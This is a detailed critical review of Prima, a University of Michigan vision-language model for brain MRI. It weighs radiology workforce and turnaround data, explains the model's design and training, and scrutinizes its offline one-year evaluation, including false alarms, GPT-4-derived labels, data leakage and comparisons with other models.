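The remaining publication, a 2023 systematic review by Fawzy and coauthors, collected studies of burnout among radiologists and the factors associated with it. Such associations don't establish that these factors cause burnout, since burnout may also make radiologists work more slowly and feel more overloaded.

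In the British census, 98% of the people who run departments were concerned about morale, stress and burnout, and 79% knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. These figures are worth taking seriously, especially given the 100% response rate, but they do not measure how often either problem occurs.

Overwork probably harms both radiologists and patients to some degree. Whether Prima would help depends on how hospitals use any time it saves. If they give each radiologist more scans, fatigue could stay the same.

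### Michigan's turnaround times

Michigan's records are the only timing data in the case for Prima. Average turnaround time rose from a low of about 18 hours in 2012 to a high of more than 2.25 days in 2024. That threefold rise is large, although comparing the lowest year with the highest makes the trend look as steep as possible.

The average is a poor guide to a typical patient's wait because a small number of very long waits raise it, and a median would have been more informative. If nine out of ten reports take 12 hours and the tenth takes 18 days, the average is 2.25 days, even though nearly everyone has a result the same day. Michigan's waits are heavily skewed in this way, and Lyu and colleagues found that waits of more than two days made up most of patients' total waiting time.

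The team said it calculated turnaround times from its main archive, which ends in May 2023, but the highest average is for 2024. That figure may come from the scans the team used to test Prima, which run to May 2024.

The cause of the rise is less certain than Lyu and colleagues implied in December 2025, when they attributed it to increasing radiology volumes. A figure caption in that version describes only a correlation, and their February 2025 preprint gave the same numbers without that explanation.

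Growing scan volume alone does not easily explain the longer waits, because the archive grew throughout two decades but the team reported a steady yearly rise in turnaround time only since 2019. Staff departures, the pandemic or a change in how the department assigned scans could all have contributed. Without figures for the number of radiologists at Michigan, it is impossible to separate these causes.

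The records also measure the wait up to the final report. If a radiologist phoned about a hemorrhage within minutes and signed the report the next day, the recorded wait is a day. Delays in urgent cases may therefore be shorter than they appear.

### Rural and weekend delays

Lyu and colleagues reported that patients in sparsely populated areas were two to five times as likely as those in urban areas to wait seven days for a report. The longest delays were in Northwest Michigan and the Upper Peninsula. Patients scanned on a weekend were twice as likely to wait three days or more.

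These figures are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Here is an invented example.

| | Waited a week | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rural patients | 100 | 900 | 1 to 9 |
| 1,000 urban patients | 40 | 960 | 1 to 24 |

Rural patients in this example are 2.5 times as likely to wait a week (10% against 4%), which is close to the odds ratio of about 2.7 (24 ÷ 9). The two measures differ more when long waits are common. If half of weekend patients and a third of weekday patients waited three days, the odds ratio would be 2, but weekend patients would be only 1.5 times as likely to wait that long. Saying that weekend patients are "twice as likely" to wait may therefore overstate the weekend effect.

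Lyu and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain the differences. If rural and urban patients had the same odds, the probability of differences at least this large would be below 0.1%, so they are almost certainly not due to chance. But the test compares raw counts, and the team describes no adjustment for other differences between the two groups.

Urgency is the most obvious confounder. People who live near Ann Arbor go to the hospital's emergency department, while people from the Upper Peninsula probably travel to the hospital mostly for planned care. Suppose that 10% of planned scans and 1% of urgent scans wait a week, wherever the patient lives. If 90% of rural patients' scans are planned but only 40% of urban patients' scans are, then 9.1% of rural patients and 4.6% of urban patients wait a week. The odds ratio is about 2.1, even though the hospital treats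 equally urgent rural and urban patients the same way.

The archive's scans from other medical centers could add to the effect. If a Michigan radiologist reinterpreted some of them weeks later, the turnaround might include the referral time. The scan year also matters, because any group that makes up more of the recent scans will have longer waits on average. Comparing planned scans from the same hospital and year would give a much better estimate.

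Rural patients may still be at a real disadvantage. A week's delay is frustrating whatever the reason, and dangerous for some diagnoses. But if rural patients wait longer mainly because of the mix of planned and urgent scans, faster reading for everyone would help more than a tool aimed at rural patients. Lyu and colleagues also found that Prima detected disease about equally well in rural and urban patients, but equal accuracy does not shorten waits.

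### Which part of the wait a fast reader could shorten

A patient's total wait has four parts, and Prima acts directly on only one of them.

| Stage | Typical length | Could Prima shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Median of 18 days for brain MRI in England (NHS England) | No |
| Scan | Usually under an hour | No |
| Reading | Median of two days in England (NHS England); average of 2.25 days at Michigan (Lyu and colleagues) | Yes, depending on how the hospital uses it |
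| Follow-up | No comparable figures for brain MRI | Possibly, through earlier referral |

The wait for an appointment is the longest measured stage in England. The Royal College of Radiologists reported that 22% of patients waited more than six weeks for a scan during 2025, against a target of 1%. Michigan has published no figures for this stage, so the share of its patients' total wait due to reading scans is unknown.

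A scan spends most of the reading stage waiting in the queue. A radiologist can interpret a brain MRI in minutes, so replacing those minutes with Prima's three seconds would barely shorten a single patient's wait. The wait depends on how many studies the department can finish each day.

Suppose a department receives 100 studies a day and reads 98. After 100 days it has a backlog of 200, and a new study waits about two days. If an AI tool raised the radiologists' output by about 4%, to 102 studies a day, they would clear the backlog in another 100 days. Worklist prioritization alone would change which patients wait longest without reducing the backlog.

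British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time reporting scans, according to the census, and much of the rest on meetings, teaching and advising other doctors. A tool that halved reporting time for every kind of scan would free about a quarter of their working hours. Prima covers only brain MRI and does not write reports, so its effect on a whole department would be much smaller, though it could be substantial for a group of neuroradiologists.

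Follow-up depends on other specialists. A stroke alert at night is useful only if someone is available to treat the patient. Of the British hospital organizations that offer interventional neuroradiology, 63% offer it around the clock. HRSA expects the US to have 89% of the neurosurgeons it needs in 2038, about the same share as for radiologists. Prima's referral suggestions might get patients to the right clinic sooner but would not add appointments there.

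### Other ways to shorten the wait

Adding training posts is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. In the Neiman projections, continued growth in residency positions adds about 5,500 US radiologists by 2055. Returning attrition to its pre-pandemic level would add 3,116. Unlike new training posts, keeping trained radiologists at work helps immediately.

Training a radiologist in Britain takes an average of 5.8 years. There are 11 applicants for each first-year post, but English hospitals must pay half the cost of a post and sometimes turn down the posts they are offered. In 2025, 38% of departments also had a recruitment freeze, twice as many as the year before, so a lack of money limits their staffing as much as a lack of radiologists.

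The Royal College of Radiologists commissioned a model in which 10% more training places would close half the shortfall and save £100 million after ten years. The model also assumes that productivity rises by 1.9% a year, or about 21% over ten years, which may account for much of the improvement.

Teleradiology, in which a radiologist reads scans from another site, is faster to arrange. It suits nights, weekends and rural hospitals, where the problem is often that nobody is on duty. British hospitals already use it heavily and spent £241 million on it in 2025. But 86% of department heads were concerned about the quality of outsourced reports, and 90% about extra work such as double-checking them. About three in ten NHS consultants also work part-time for teleradiology companies, so some of this money pays for more hours from the same people.

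Giving tasks to other staff or adding administrative support also looks promising. In British departments that had done so, 70% of heads thought productivity had increased, compared with 59% in those with new or upgraded scanners and 28% in those that had adopted AI. These figures reflect impressions rather than measured productivity, and some of the AI tools were new.

Elizabeth Rula, the Neiman Institute's executive director, favors reducing unnecessary scans. In Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology*, she called systems that could do this "probably the most important solution" with broad reach.

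The simplest way to reduce Michigan's weekend delays may be to pay more neuroradiologists to read scans on those days. Unlike Prima, they would produce finished reports, but they would cost more per scan, and the hospital would have to find people willing to work those shifts. A hospital considering Prima should compare it with that option as well as with leaving the queue as it is.

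## How Prima reads a brain MRI

Prima condenses a study into a long list of numbers and uses that list to score a fixed set of diagnoses, urgency levels and referrals. This design is practical for a hospital because Prima accepts whatever sequences the scanner produced and runs in seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). But the published times probably leave out much of the surrounding work, and the more accurate version needs a commercial AI model that the hospital doesn't control.

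### From images to scores

Lyu and colleagues described the following steps in their December preprint.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | One sequence | Blocks of 32 × 32 pixels by 4 slices |
| Compression | One block (4,096 brightness values) | 256 numbers |
| Sequence transformer | All blocks of one sequence, plus its name | 1,024 numbers |
| Study transformer | The results for all sequences, plus the study's name | 10,240 numbers |
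| Classifiers | The 10,240 numbers | 52 diagnosis scores, 3 urgency levels, 15 referral scores |

Before cutting each sequence into blocks, software rotates it to a standard orientation, rescales its slices to 256 × 256 pixels and makes them at least 4 mm thick. Thicker slices reduce computation but may blur lesions only a few millimeters across. A sequence of 40 slices gives 640 blocks (8 × 8 × 10), and the software discards those that show only background.

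The compression network is a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its encoder shrinks a block to a sixteenth of its size. During training, the network matches each encoder output to the nearest entry in a codebook of 8,192 learned patterns, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the original block from that entry. A limited codebook suits brain scans because the same anatomy and many of the same abnormalities recur across patients. The team also shuffled the blocks' axes at random so that the encoder would encode tissue similarly whichever direction the scanner had sliced it.

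A transformer is a neural network that weighs each part of its input against every other part. Prima's 15-layer sequence transformer processes one MRI sequence at a time. It needs the sequence's name as input because the same tissue can look dark in one sequence and bright in another. A four-layer study transformer then combines the results.

Dividing the work this way saves a lot of computing. With 25 sequences of 640 blocks, a single transformer would compare 16,000 blocks with one another. Comparing blocks only within their own sequence reduces the number of comparisons to about a twenty-fifth. The division also seems to improve performance, since the mean AUROC fell from 90.1% to 85.6% when the team used one transformer for everything.

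The classifiers are small three-layer networks. The diagnosis classifier scores each of the 52 labels separately, so several scores can be high at once. Some labels are not diseases, including midline shift, in which something has pushed the brain to one side, and signs of earlier surgery, such as a catheter.

The urgency and referral classifiers were trained on a table that assigns an urgency level and specialists to each diagnosis, rather than on how doctors handled the patients. A patient whose subdural hematoma has been shrinking for weeks could get the same high rating as one with a new hematoma from a fall. This is a serious limitation for worklist prioritization, since a follow-up scan of a known problem is often less urgent than a scan that shows a new one.

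### Learning from Michigan's reports

To train Prima, the team searched the health system's archive for MRIs of the head and neck and found 279,908. It dropped 56,502 that had no radiology report, 1,744 with fewer than two sequences and 515 with corrupted data, which left 221,147 studies from more than 170,000 patients. This selection was narrower than in Fromson's account, in which the team trained Prima on every MRI since the health system began storing scans digitally.

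Nobody could label that many scans by hand, so the team used the reports that radiologists had already written. It first had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, shorten each report to a list of abnormal findings. One sample report concerns a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer had spread to his brain. The shortened version lists a metastasis in the cerebellum, brain volume loss normal for his age, damage to small blood vessels, and cysts in the sinuses. The radiologist had called the metastasis "stable", but GPT-3.5 left that word out because the team had told it to remove comparisons with earlier scans. This instruction was reasonable because Prima sees one study at a time, but it also meant that Prima could not learn to tell a stable tumor from a growing one.

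Training on full reports lowered the mean AUROC to 87.5% because the reports contain clues unrelated to disease, such as a radiologist's favorite phrases. A model can use these clues to match scans with reports without learning much about brains.

The training method is contrastive learning, in which a model learns to match items that belong together. The team gave Prima a batch of studies and their shortened reports. The two transformers converted each study into numbers, and GPT-2, a small language model that the team had first trained on radiology reports, did the same for each report. Training then adjusted the networks so that each study's numbers resembled those of its own report more than those of the other reports in the batch. The penalty for study *i* is

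−log [ exp(*t* · *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t* · *s*ᵢⱼ) ]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between study *i* and report *j*, and *t* is a scale that the model also learns. The fraction works like the probability that Prima would pick the right report from the batch. If it is 80%, the penalty is 0.22, and if it is 10%, the penalty is 2.3. A second penalty does the same in reverse, matching each report to the right study.

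Normal scans are a problem for this method because their reports are nearly interchangeable. About 40% of the training studies had no significant abnormality, so the team sampled the abnormal ones four times as often. Abnormal studies would then make up about six in seven of the studies used at this stage, a far higher share than a radiologist sees.

The team also added a patient-discrimination term, with a weight of 0.03 compared with 1 for the contrastive penalties. All sequences in a study show the same brain, so this term penalizes the model unless their numbers are more similar to one another than to those of other studies. Despite its small weight, the term made training more than five times as fast. The final run still took about 50 days on eight GPUs.

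After this, the team froze the transformers and trained the classifiers. A keyword search picked out relevant reports, and GPT-4 produced the diagnosis labels by answering yes-or-no questions about each one. A co-author with expertise in neuroradiology checked about 100 reports for each of five diagnoses and agreed with GPT-4 94% of the time. Prima therefore learned about disease entirely from what Michigan's radiologists wrote, and if they regularly overlooked some finding, it probably learned to overlook it too.

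### Why Prima is not a chatbot

Prima cannot answer a doctor's questions, although the phrase "ChatGPT for medical imaging" suggests that it can. It is a vision language model, but it uses GPT-2 only during training. When a new study arrives, the classifiers produce only scores. According to Zhao and colleagues, the lab's later Neuro-VL can discuss a scan and draft a report.

Because the list is fixed, Prima also gives no score for conditions outside it. Alzheimer's disease, for example, is not among the 52 labels, so Lyu and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to test Prima on it. Prima can partly overcome this limit by comparing a scan directly with the name of a condition, because it was trained to match images with text. But this method's mean AUROC on the 52 listed diagnoses was only 75.7%, so it is a poor substitute for a trained classifier.

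The University of Michigan's technology-transfer listing states that Prima can justify its decisions by highlighting findings in the image and "explaining its reasoning". The published model does highlight findings, but it produces no explanation in words.

### What matters for installation

The listing also calls Prima "plug-and play", which is partly fair. Many earlier models needed someone to pick out particular sequences first. Prima accepts all of a study's sequences, in any number and from any plane, because the same transformer processes each one and the study transformer can combine any number of results. The team also left out whole sequences at random during training, so Prima learned from incomplete studies too.

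It may not matter much either if a hospital names its sequences differently from Michigan. When the team replaced every sequence name with "unk", for unknown, the mean AUROC fell by only 0.2 points, although a misleading name could do more harm than a missing one.

However, Prima can accept a sequence and still read it badly. In one of the team's examples, it recognized a tumor of the balance nerve on a standard contrast-enhanced image but missed it on a specialized inner-ear sequence, which was rare in the training data. A hospital with unusual protocols could have many such cases.

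Prima's hardware requirements are modest, so computing power is unlikely to hold back a rollout. Its two transformers have 56.6 million parameters, which is small for a current AI model. Lyu and colleagues report that Prima processes a study in under three seconds on one GPU. They also report a much faster rate of 29,438 studies in about 75 minutes, or 0.15 seconds per study, on one GPU with eight processor cores. At that rate, a single GPU would take about two days to process the million or so brain MRIs that the NHS does in a year.

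The preprint does not specify where either measurement starts and stops. In a working hospital, the time from scan to alert would also include some or all of these steps:

- The scanner sends its last sequence to the PACS, and software recognizes that the study is complete.
- The PACS copies about 1,600 slices to the computer that runs Prima.
- That computer reorients, rescales, cuts and compresses the images.
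- Another program collects the patient's history and converts it into numbers.
- The scores reach the worklist, or a message reaches a doctor.

The 75-minute run probably skipped the first three steps. If the test studies were as large as the training studies, the run processed about 10,000 slices a second, and eight processor cores would have difficulty preparing raw images that quickly. The team had saved compressed blocks in advance for training and may well have done the same for this run.

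The missing steps might add from seconds to several minutes. That delay hardly matters for a routine scan at Michigan, where the average report takes more than two days, but it could matter for a stroke. It would be easy to measure on a live feed, but the Michigan team instead copied scans out of the PACS through a research interface and analyzed them on a university computing cluster.

### The dependence on OpenAI

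Prima's diagnosis classifier has two versions. One uses only the MRI study, and the other also uses the patient's history and the reason for the scan, which raises the mean AUROC by about two points. For the second version, the team used GPT-4o-mini to extract this information from the radiology report and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to convert it into 1,536 numbers. The classifier takes these as input along with the 10,240 numbers from the images.

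A hospital could not copy this procedure exactly, because Prima is meant to run before a report exists. The hospital would have to use the doctor's order or the medical record instead, and their wording may differ from that of the reports. It would also need an arrangement for sending patients' details to an outside service.

The larger problem is that the hospital would not control the embedding model. Lyu and colleagues promised to release Prima's own parameters, but text-embedding-3-small belongs to OpenAI. If that model became unavailable, a replacement would give different numbers for the same text, so someone would have to retrain the classifier and test it again. For a medical device, that could be slow and expensive.

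This concern is realistic. In 2026 OpenAI emailed customers that it would retire the model, then withdrew the statement as a mistake, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, lists 15 April 2027 for text-embedding-3-small in its retirement schedule. OpenAI warns in its documentation that software built on its models "may need occasional updates to keep working".

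The simplest solution is to use the MRI-only version, which a hospital could run entirely on its own computers. That seems worth losing two points of AUROC, at least in a first trial.

### What the heat maps show

Prima's highlighted images come from a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes 3,000 copies of one sequence, each with a different random set of blocks missing. Prima scores each copy for a given diagnosis. LIME then fits a linear formula to estimate how much each block raises or lowers the score, and colors the blocks with the most influence.

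Doing this for all 25 sequences of an average study could take as much computing as processing 3,000 whole studies, or up to eight minutes at the speed of the 75-minute run. The three-second figure almost certainly does not include this time.

The maps usually highlight the right places. Lyu and colleagues tested them on a public collection of brain tumor scans in which experts had outlined the tumors. The most influential block overlapped the tumor 83% of the time, versus 10% for a block chosen at random. At least one of the top three blocks overlapped it 98% of the time, versus 28% for random blocks. The highlighted area also changes with the diagnosis. In a patient with a tumor at the back of the brain and enlarged ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces), LIME highlighted the tumor for the tumor diagnosis and the ventricles for the enlarged-ventricle diagnosis.

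A map shows where Prima found its evidence, but a diagnosis also depends on what the evidence was. In one of the team's cases, the patient had a brain abscess, which appears on MRI as a bright ring. Prima correctly scored abscess highly, but high-grade glioma, a malignant brain tumor, was also among its top scores. Both scores probably came from the same ring. If Prima had ranked the tumor first, the map could have looked just as convincing, even though the two conditions can require very different treatments.

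The blocks are also coarse. Each covers an eighth of the image's width, roughly 3 cm on a typical brain scan, and is at least 16 mm thick. A block can easily contain a lesion together with swelling or a surgical scar, and the map cannot separate their effects. The team also ran LIME on one sequence at a time, while Prima's diagnosis draws on all of them and sometimes on the patient's history, so the map explains a somewhat different prediction from the one a doctor would see.

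A better test would alter the lesion itself, for example by digitally replacing it with healthy tissue, and check whether the diagnosis disappears. It would also help to know whether the maps highlight the lesion just as often when Prima is wrong. If they do, a well-placed highlight would not be a reason to trust the diagnosis, though radiologists could still use the maps to find a lesion quickly or to dismiss an alert when the highlighted area is plainly normal.

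## The one-year test on stored Michigan scans

Prima did well in its main test, with a mean AUROC of 90.1% across 52 diagnoses. It used only the images, which came from a year of scans newer than any in its training data. But the test measured how closely Prima's diagnoses matched Michigan's radiology reports, and a hospital can't work out from the headline results how many false alarms to expect. For rare conditions, most of Prima's alarms would probably be false.

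### How the team ran the test

Lyu and colleagues tested Prima on the 29,435 brain MRI studies that Michigan's patients had between 1 June 2023 and 30 May 2024. The training scans end just before that period, which is a strength because a random split would have mixed old and new scans and made the test easier.

The total varies slightly between sources. Lyu and colleagues gave 29,431 in the journal abstract, a difference too small to matter. Fromson's *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI* gave "more than 30,000", which is a little too high.

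The team included patients "without exclusion" but applied the same filters that had removed 21% of the studies from the training data. The preprint does not include the percentage removed from the test year. A hospital running Prima on new scans would also have to deal with incomplete or corrupted studies.

Lyu and colleagues called the study prospective in their first preprint in February 2025. By December they had changed this to "offline" in most places, which is more accurate. The team ran Prima on stored scans, so its output had no effect on anyone's care. In a silent prospective test, the team would have run Prima on each scan as it arrived. Fromson wrote that the team tested the technology "over the course of a year", which readers could easily take to mean a year of use.

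The team calculated beforehand that it needed at least 22,338 studies, but that minimum was for a different question, whether Prima could tell normal scans from abnormal ones better than an earlier model by Gauriau and coauthors, which had an AUROC of 78%. The preprint gives no AUROC for this task, although a dependable "normal" result might be more useful to a busy department than a list of 52 scores.

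A large total also doesn't guarantee many cases of each disease. Only 335 of the 221,147 training studies were labeled with Dandy-Walker malformation, a defect of the cerebellum present from birth. At the same rate, the test year would include about 45 such studies.

### The main results

| Task | Result | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 52 diagnoses, images only | Mean AUROC 90.1% | GPT-4's reading of the radiology report |
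| 52 diagnoses, images and clinical history | Mean AUROC 92.0% | GPT-4's reading of the radiology report |
| Urgency (normal, medium or high) | Correlation 0.69 | A table that gives each diagnosis an urgency level |
| Referral to six kinds of neurosurgeon | Mean AUROC 85.1% | A table that matches diagnoses to specialists |
| Referral to nine kinds of neurologist | Mean AUROC 89.1% | A table that matches diagnoses to specialists |

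With the clinical history included, the AUROC ranged from 78.3% for arachnoid cysts to 99.7% for high-grade gliomas. The mean gives every diagnosis equal weight, so Dandy-Walker malformation counts as much as hemorrhage. Lyu and colleagues also averaged the results by type of disease, apparently for the version that uses only images. The table shows 10 of their 15 categories.

| Category | Mean AUROC |
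|---|---|
| Developmental | 96.7% |
| Inflammatory | 95.2% |
| Pediatric tumors | 95.0% |
| Adult tumors | 92.3% |
| Ischemic (strokes and small vessel disease) | 88.5% |
| Hemorrhage | 87.7% |
| Trauma | 86.6% |
| Vascular malformations | 85.3% |
| Infections | 85.0% |
| Cysts | 77.5% |

Hemorrhage, stroke, trauma and infection are the main reasons to read a brain MRI urgently, and Prima's AUROC is below its overall mean in all four categories. A hospital that wants Prima mainly for emergencies can therefore expect an AUROC closer to 87% than 92%.

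One of the team's examples may help explain Prima's weakness with bleeding. In a patient with blood around the brain, Prima recognized the blood on a contrast-enhanced image but struggled on a T2* sequence, where fresh blood looks dark. Lyu and colleagues noted that computer vision models often have trouble with dark objects. This weakness matters because radiologists rely on T2* sequences to look for blood.

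The glioma result may be better than a hospital would see with new patients. People with high-grade gliomas have many scans after surgery, and each counts as a separate study. A surgical cavity and a history that names the tumor make these patients easy to recognize. Finding a tumor that nobody suspects is harder and matters more. Reporting results separately for first scans and follow-up scans could show how much harder it is.

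The urgency result, a correlation of 0.69, is moderately good. A correlation of 1 would mean that Prima's scores rise in exact proportion to the three urgency levels, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The scores account for about half of the variation in urgency (0.69 squared is 0.48). The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.68 to 0.70, but only because the test is large. A hospital can't work out from a correlation how many emergencies would end up at the bottom of the worklist. Reassuringly, Lyu and colleagues found that Prima confused normal with high urgency less often than it confused neighboring levels.

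### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a condition affects 1% of patients, and Prima detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition, and Prima flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 patients who don't have it. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

Prima also scores each scan for 52 labels. If each label has a 10% chance of a false flag on a normal scan, normal scans would average about five false flags each (52 × 0.1 = 5.2). The false flags would probably cluster on some scans, since a scan that looks a little like one tumor also looks a little like several others, but that wouldn't change the average.

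These invented numbers assume better performance than Prima showed in the test. If the scores of patients with and without a condition follow bell curves of equal width, 90% sensitivity at 90% specificity requires an AUROC of about 96.5%. Prima's mean AUROC with the clinical history was 92%, which corresponds to about 84% sensitivity at 84% specificity. The hospital could reduce the false flags with a stricter cut-off, but Prima would then miss many more cases.

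| Example | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 1% prevalence | Accuracy | False flags per normal scan (52 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example above | 90% | 90% | 8% | 90% | 5.2 |
| AUROC of 92%, balanced cut-off | 84% | 84% | 5% | 84% | 8.3 |
| AUROC of 92%, strict cut-off | 37% | 99% | 27% | 98% | 0.5 |

Michigan did about 80 brain MRIs a day in the test year. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, an alert for a single condition that affects 1% of patients would be right about five times a week and wrong about 56 times. At that rate, a stroke neurologist would probably soon stop responding to the alerts.

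The problem is smaller when a condition is more common. At 10% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of 50%. The hospital could also limit alerts to a few urgent diagnoses, or use the scores only to reorder the worklist. A false flag does less harm in a reordered worklist, because a radiologist still reads every scan and the mistake only moves one patient ahead of others.

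Doctors could also misread the scores. For each diagnosis, the team weighted the training examples so that the patients with the condition counted as much in total as those without it. This keeps the model from ignoring rare diseases, but it inflates the scores. In a perfectly trained model, a score of 90% for a condition with 1% prevalence would correspond to a real probability of about 8%, and a score of 50% would correspond to 1%, the average patient's risk.

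Lyu and colleagues described the scores as well calibrated, meaning that they match how often Prima is right. But they checked the scores against balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which also treats the groups of patients with and without a condition as equally large. A hospital that knows how common each condition is among its own patients could correct the scores with a simple formula, and should do so before showing them to anyone.

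### Where the 97.5% figure may come from

Fromson gave no basis for the claim that Prima detected conditions with "up to 97.5% accuracy". The journal abstract contains only the mean AUROC of 92.0%. The closest match is the true positive rate of 97.53% that Lyu and colleagues reported in the December preprint for gliomas in BraTS, a public collection of brain tumor scans.

If that is the source, the figure comes from outside the one-year test, and it is a sensitivity rather than an accuracy. Every patient in the collection has a glioma, so a model that flagged everyone would score 100%. The 97.5% could instead be the accuracy for one of the 52 diagnoses. Lyu and colleagues list a supplementary table of classification metrics, but the preprint does not include it, so the origin of the figure is unconfirmed.

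Under either explanation, Prima's performance on a typical diagnosis would be lower. The mean AUROC also can't be read as an overall accuracy. In the table above, a model with an AUROC of 92% is 84% accurate at one cut-off and 98% accurate at another, but at the second it misses nearly two thirds of the cases. Patients who read the release could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Prima gets 97.5% of diagnoses right.

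### What counted as a correct diagnosis

The test labels came from the same process as the training labels, a keyword search followed by GPT-4, so a diagnosis counted as correct if GPT-4 had found it in the radiologist's report. The team did not check the labels against biopsies, later scans or a second radiologist's reading.

This can lower or raise Prima's measured accuracy. If Prima detects a small tumor that the radiologist overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm. If both miss the tumor, the test counts a correct negative. Some reports also leave the diagnosis open, for example by listing both abscess and tumor as possibilities, but GPT-4 still had to choose yes or no for each.

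For the five diagnoses in the expert check of GPT-4's labels, the results per 100 reports were as follows.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with expert | GPT-4 said yes, expert said no | GPT-4 said no, expert said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischemic stroke | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Brain abscess | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Arachnoid cyst | 93 | 0 | 7 |
| Meningioma | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| Chiari malformation | 94 | 6 | 0 |

The average agreement of 94% is good for automatic labeling, but it measures how well GPT-4 reads reports, not whether the reports are right. The error rate was also higher for some diagnoses. GPT-4 labeled 29 reports as showing a Chiari malformation, in which part of the cerebellum extends into the spinal canal, and the expert rejected six of those labels (21%).

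The samples contained far more disease than an ordinary set of reports would. For example, the expert judged that 73 of the 100 reports in the arachnoid cyst sample described a cyst. When a condition is rare, wrongly labeling even a small fraction of the patients without it can produce a large share of the apparent cases. The keyword search limits this problem, but the team did not measure by how much.

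Random labeling errors usually lower the measured AUROC, so Prima's true AUROC may be somewhat higher than 90.1%. Blind spots that Prima learned from Michigan's radiologists raise the measured AUROC, because the test can't detect them. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

The urgency and referral results show only whether Prima can use the images to reproduce the team's table of urgency levels and specialists. They don't show whether a patient needed an operation that night or which specialist eventually saw them. Michigan's records presumably contain both facts, so the team could run a much more convincing test without new scans.

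### Clues in the patient's history

Part of the two-point gain from adding the patient's history may come from text that reveals the diagnosis. Lyu and colleagues write in the preprint's main text that the history came from the electronic medical record, but according to their methods it came from the radiology report, the same source as the diagnosis labels.

In the sample report about the 73-year-old man with lung cancer, for example, the history section reads "NSCLC with brain mets" (non-small cell lung cancer that has spread to the brain). A classifier that receives this line can give brain metastasis a high score without using the images.

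This is somewhat fair to other methods, since radiologists get similar hints, and a doctor's order for the same scan might well mention the metastases. But the history in a finished report may be more complete than the order, especially if the radiologist added details from the patient's record. The images-only result of 90.1% is the safer figure. To measure the history's effect, the team could test a classifier that receives only the history, or repeat the test with the original orders.

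### Patients who appear in both training and test data

Lyu and colleagues split the scans by date and do not describe removing patients who were already in the training data. Taken literally, "without exclusion" means that returning patients stayed in the test. There were probably many, because people with brain tumors or multiple sclerosis have scans for years.

A returning patient's new scan often looks much like the old one, with the same anatomy, surgical scar and reported diagnosis. Prima could do well on such a scan partly because it was trained on an almost identical one. This is fairly realistic for Michigan, where a hospital using Prima would also have returning patients. At any other hospital, every patient would be new to the model, so the Michigan results may overstate how well it would perform there.

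The size of the effect is unknown, but the team could easily measure it by recalculating the AUROC for patients who had no Michigan scan before June 2023. The laboratory has since adopted a stricter design. For Neuro-VL, Zhao and colleagues split the data by date and also kept all of each patient's scans on the same side of the split.

A smaller concern is that the team used the test scans more than once. It compared alternative designs for Prima on them, and it added the clinical history for the second preprint, after the first had reported results on the same year of scans. Choosing a design because it does well on the test data inflates the final result, though probably only slightly with more than 29,000 studies.

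### Weak competitors, and no radiologists

The release's claim that Prima outperformed other state-of-the-art models is true of the models the team tested, but most of those were old when the paper appeared. They included OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, and medical models such as BiomedCLIP, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, from 2023. Most of them work on flat images rather than whole MRI studies. The team could not include OpenAI's GPT models because those models would not produce diagnoses from MRI images.

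In February 2025, Lyu and colleagues wrote that Prima beat every competitor by more than 30%. The comparison favored Prima, because it had a classifier trained on Michigan's labels and the other models did not. In December they added a fairer comparison by training the same kind of classifier on top of each competing image model. BLIP-2, a general-purpose model, then reached a mean AUROC of 88.0%, and BiomedCLIP did equally well, which reduced Prima's lead from more than 30 points to about two.

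This comparison, probably the most informative in the paper, suggests that much of Prima's performance comes from the size of Michigan's archive and its labels, and less from the model's design. The design does help when no trained classifier is available. In that test, Prima's mean AUROC was 75.7%, while the competing image models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than chance.

The team did not ask any radiologists to read the same scans, so the test can't show whether Prima is better or worse than they are. Lyu and colleagues mention that expert neuroradiologists have a reported accuracy of over 94%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Prima's 92.0%, which is an AUROC. The three studies behind the 94% also used other patients, and one of them was a review of CT in adults.

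The existing labels could not settle the question either, because they come from the radiologists' reports, so the radiologists would score almost perfectly by definition. A fair comparison needs an independent standard, such as biopsy results or the agreement of several experts, and radiologists who read the scans under normal conditions. Kondepudi and colleagues took a step toward this when they had three clinical experts judge NeuroVFM's reports without knowing which model had written them.

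### Did Prima work equally well for everyone?

Lyu and colleagues compared Prima's sensitivity in various patient groups with its sensitivity in the whole test population. They also calculated the AUROC for each group, and the differences were small.

| Grouping | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Region | 90% in Northwest Michigan and the Upper Peninsula, 91% in Southeast Michigan |
| Race | 90% for Black and Asian patients, 91% for white patients |
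| Sex | 91% for women and men |
| Age | 91% for under 34, 34 to 61 and over 61 |
| Insurance | 91% for Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance |
| Scanner maker | 90% for Siemens, 92% for Philips and GE |

Sensitivity was significantly lower in only one group, patients aged 34 to 61, which includes a large share of working-age adults. Lyu and colleagues suggested that this was because people of this age have a wider variety of diagnoses. That may be right, but they did not test it.

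These results make a large gap in overall performance unlikely, but the method could still miss gaps that matter. For each comparison, the team drew 200 patients at random from the group and 200 with matching diagnoses from the whole population, calculated the sensitivity in each sample, and repeated this 20 times.

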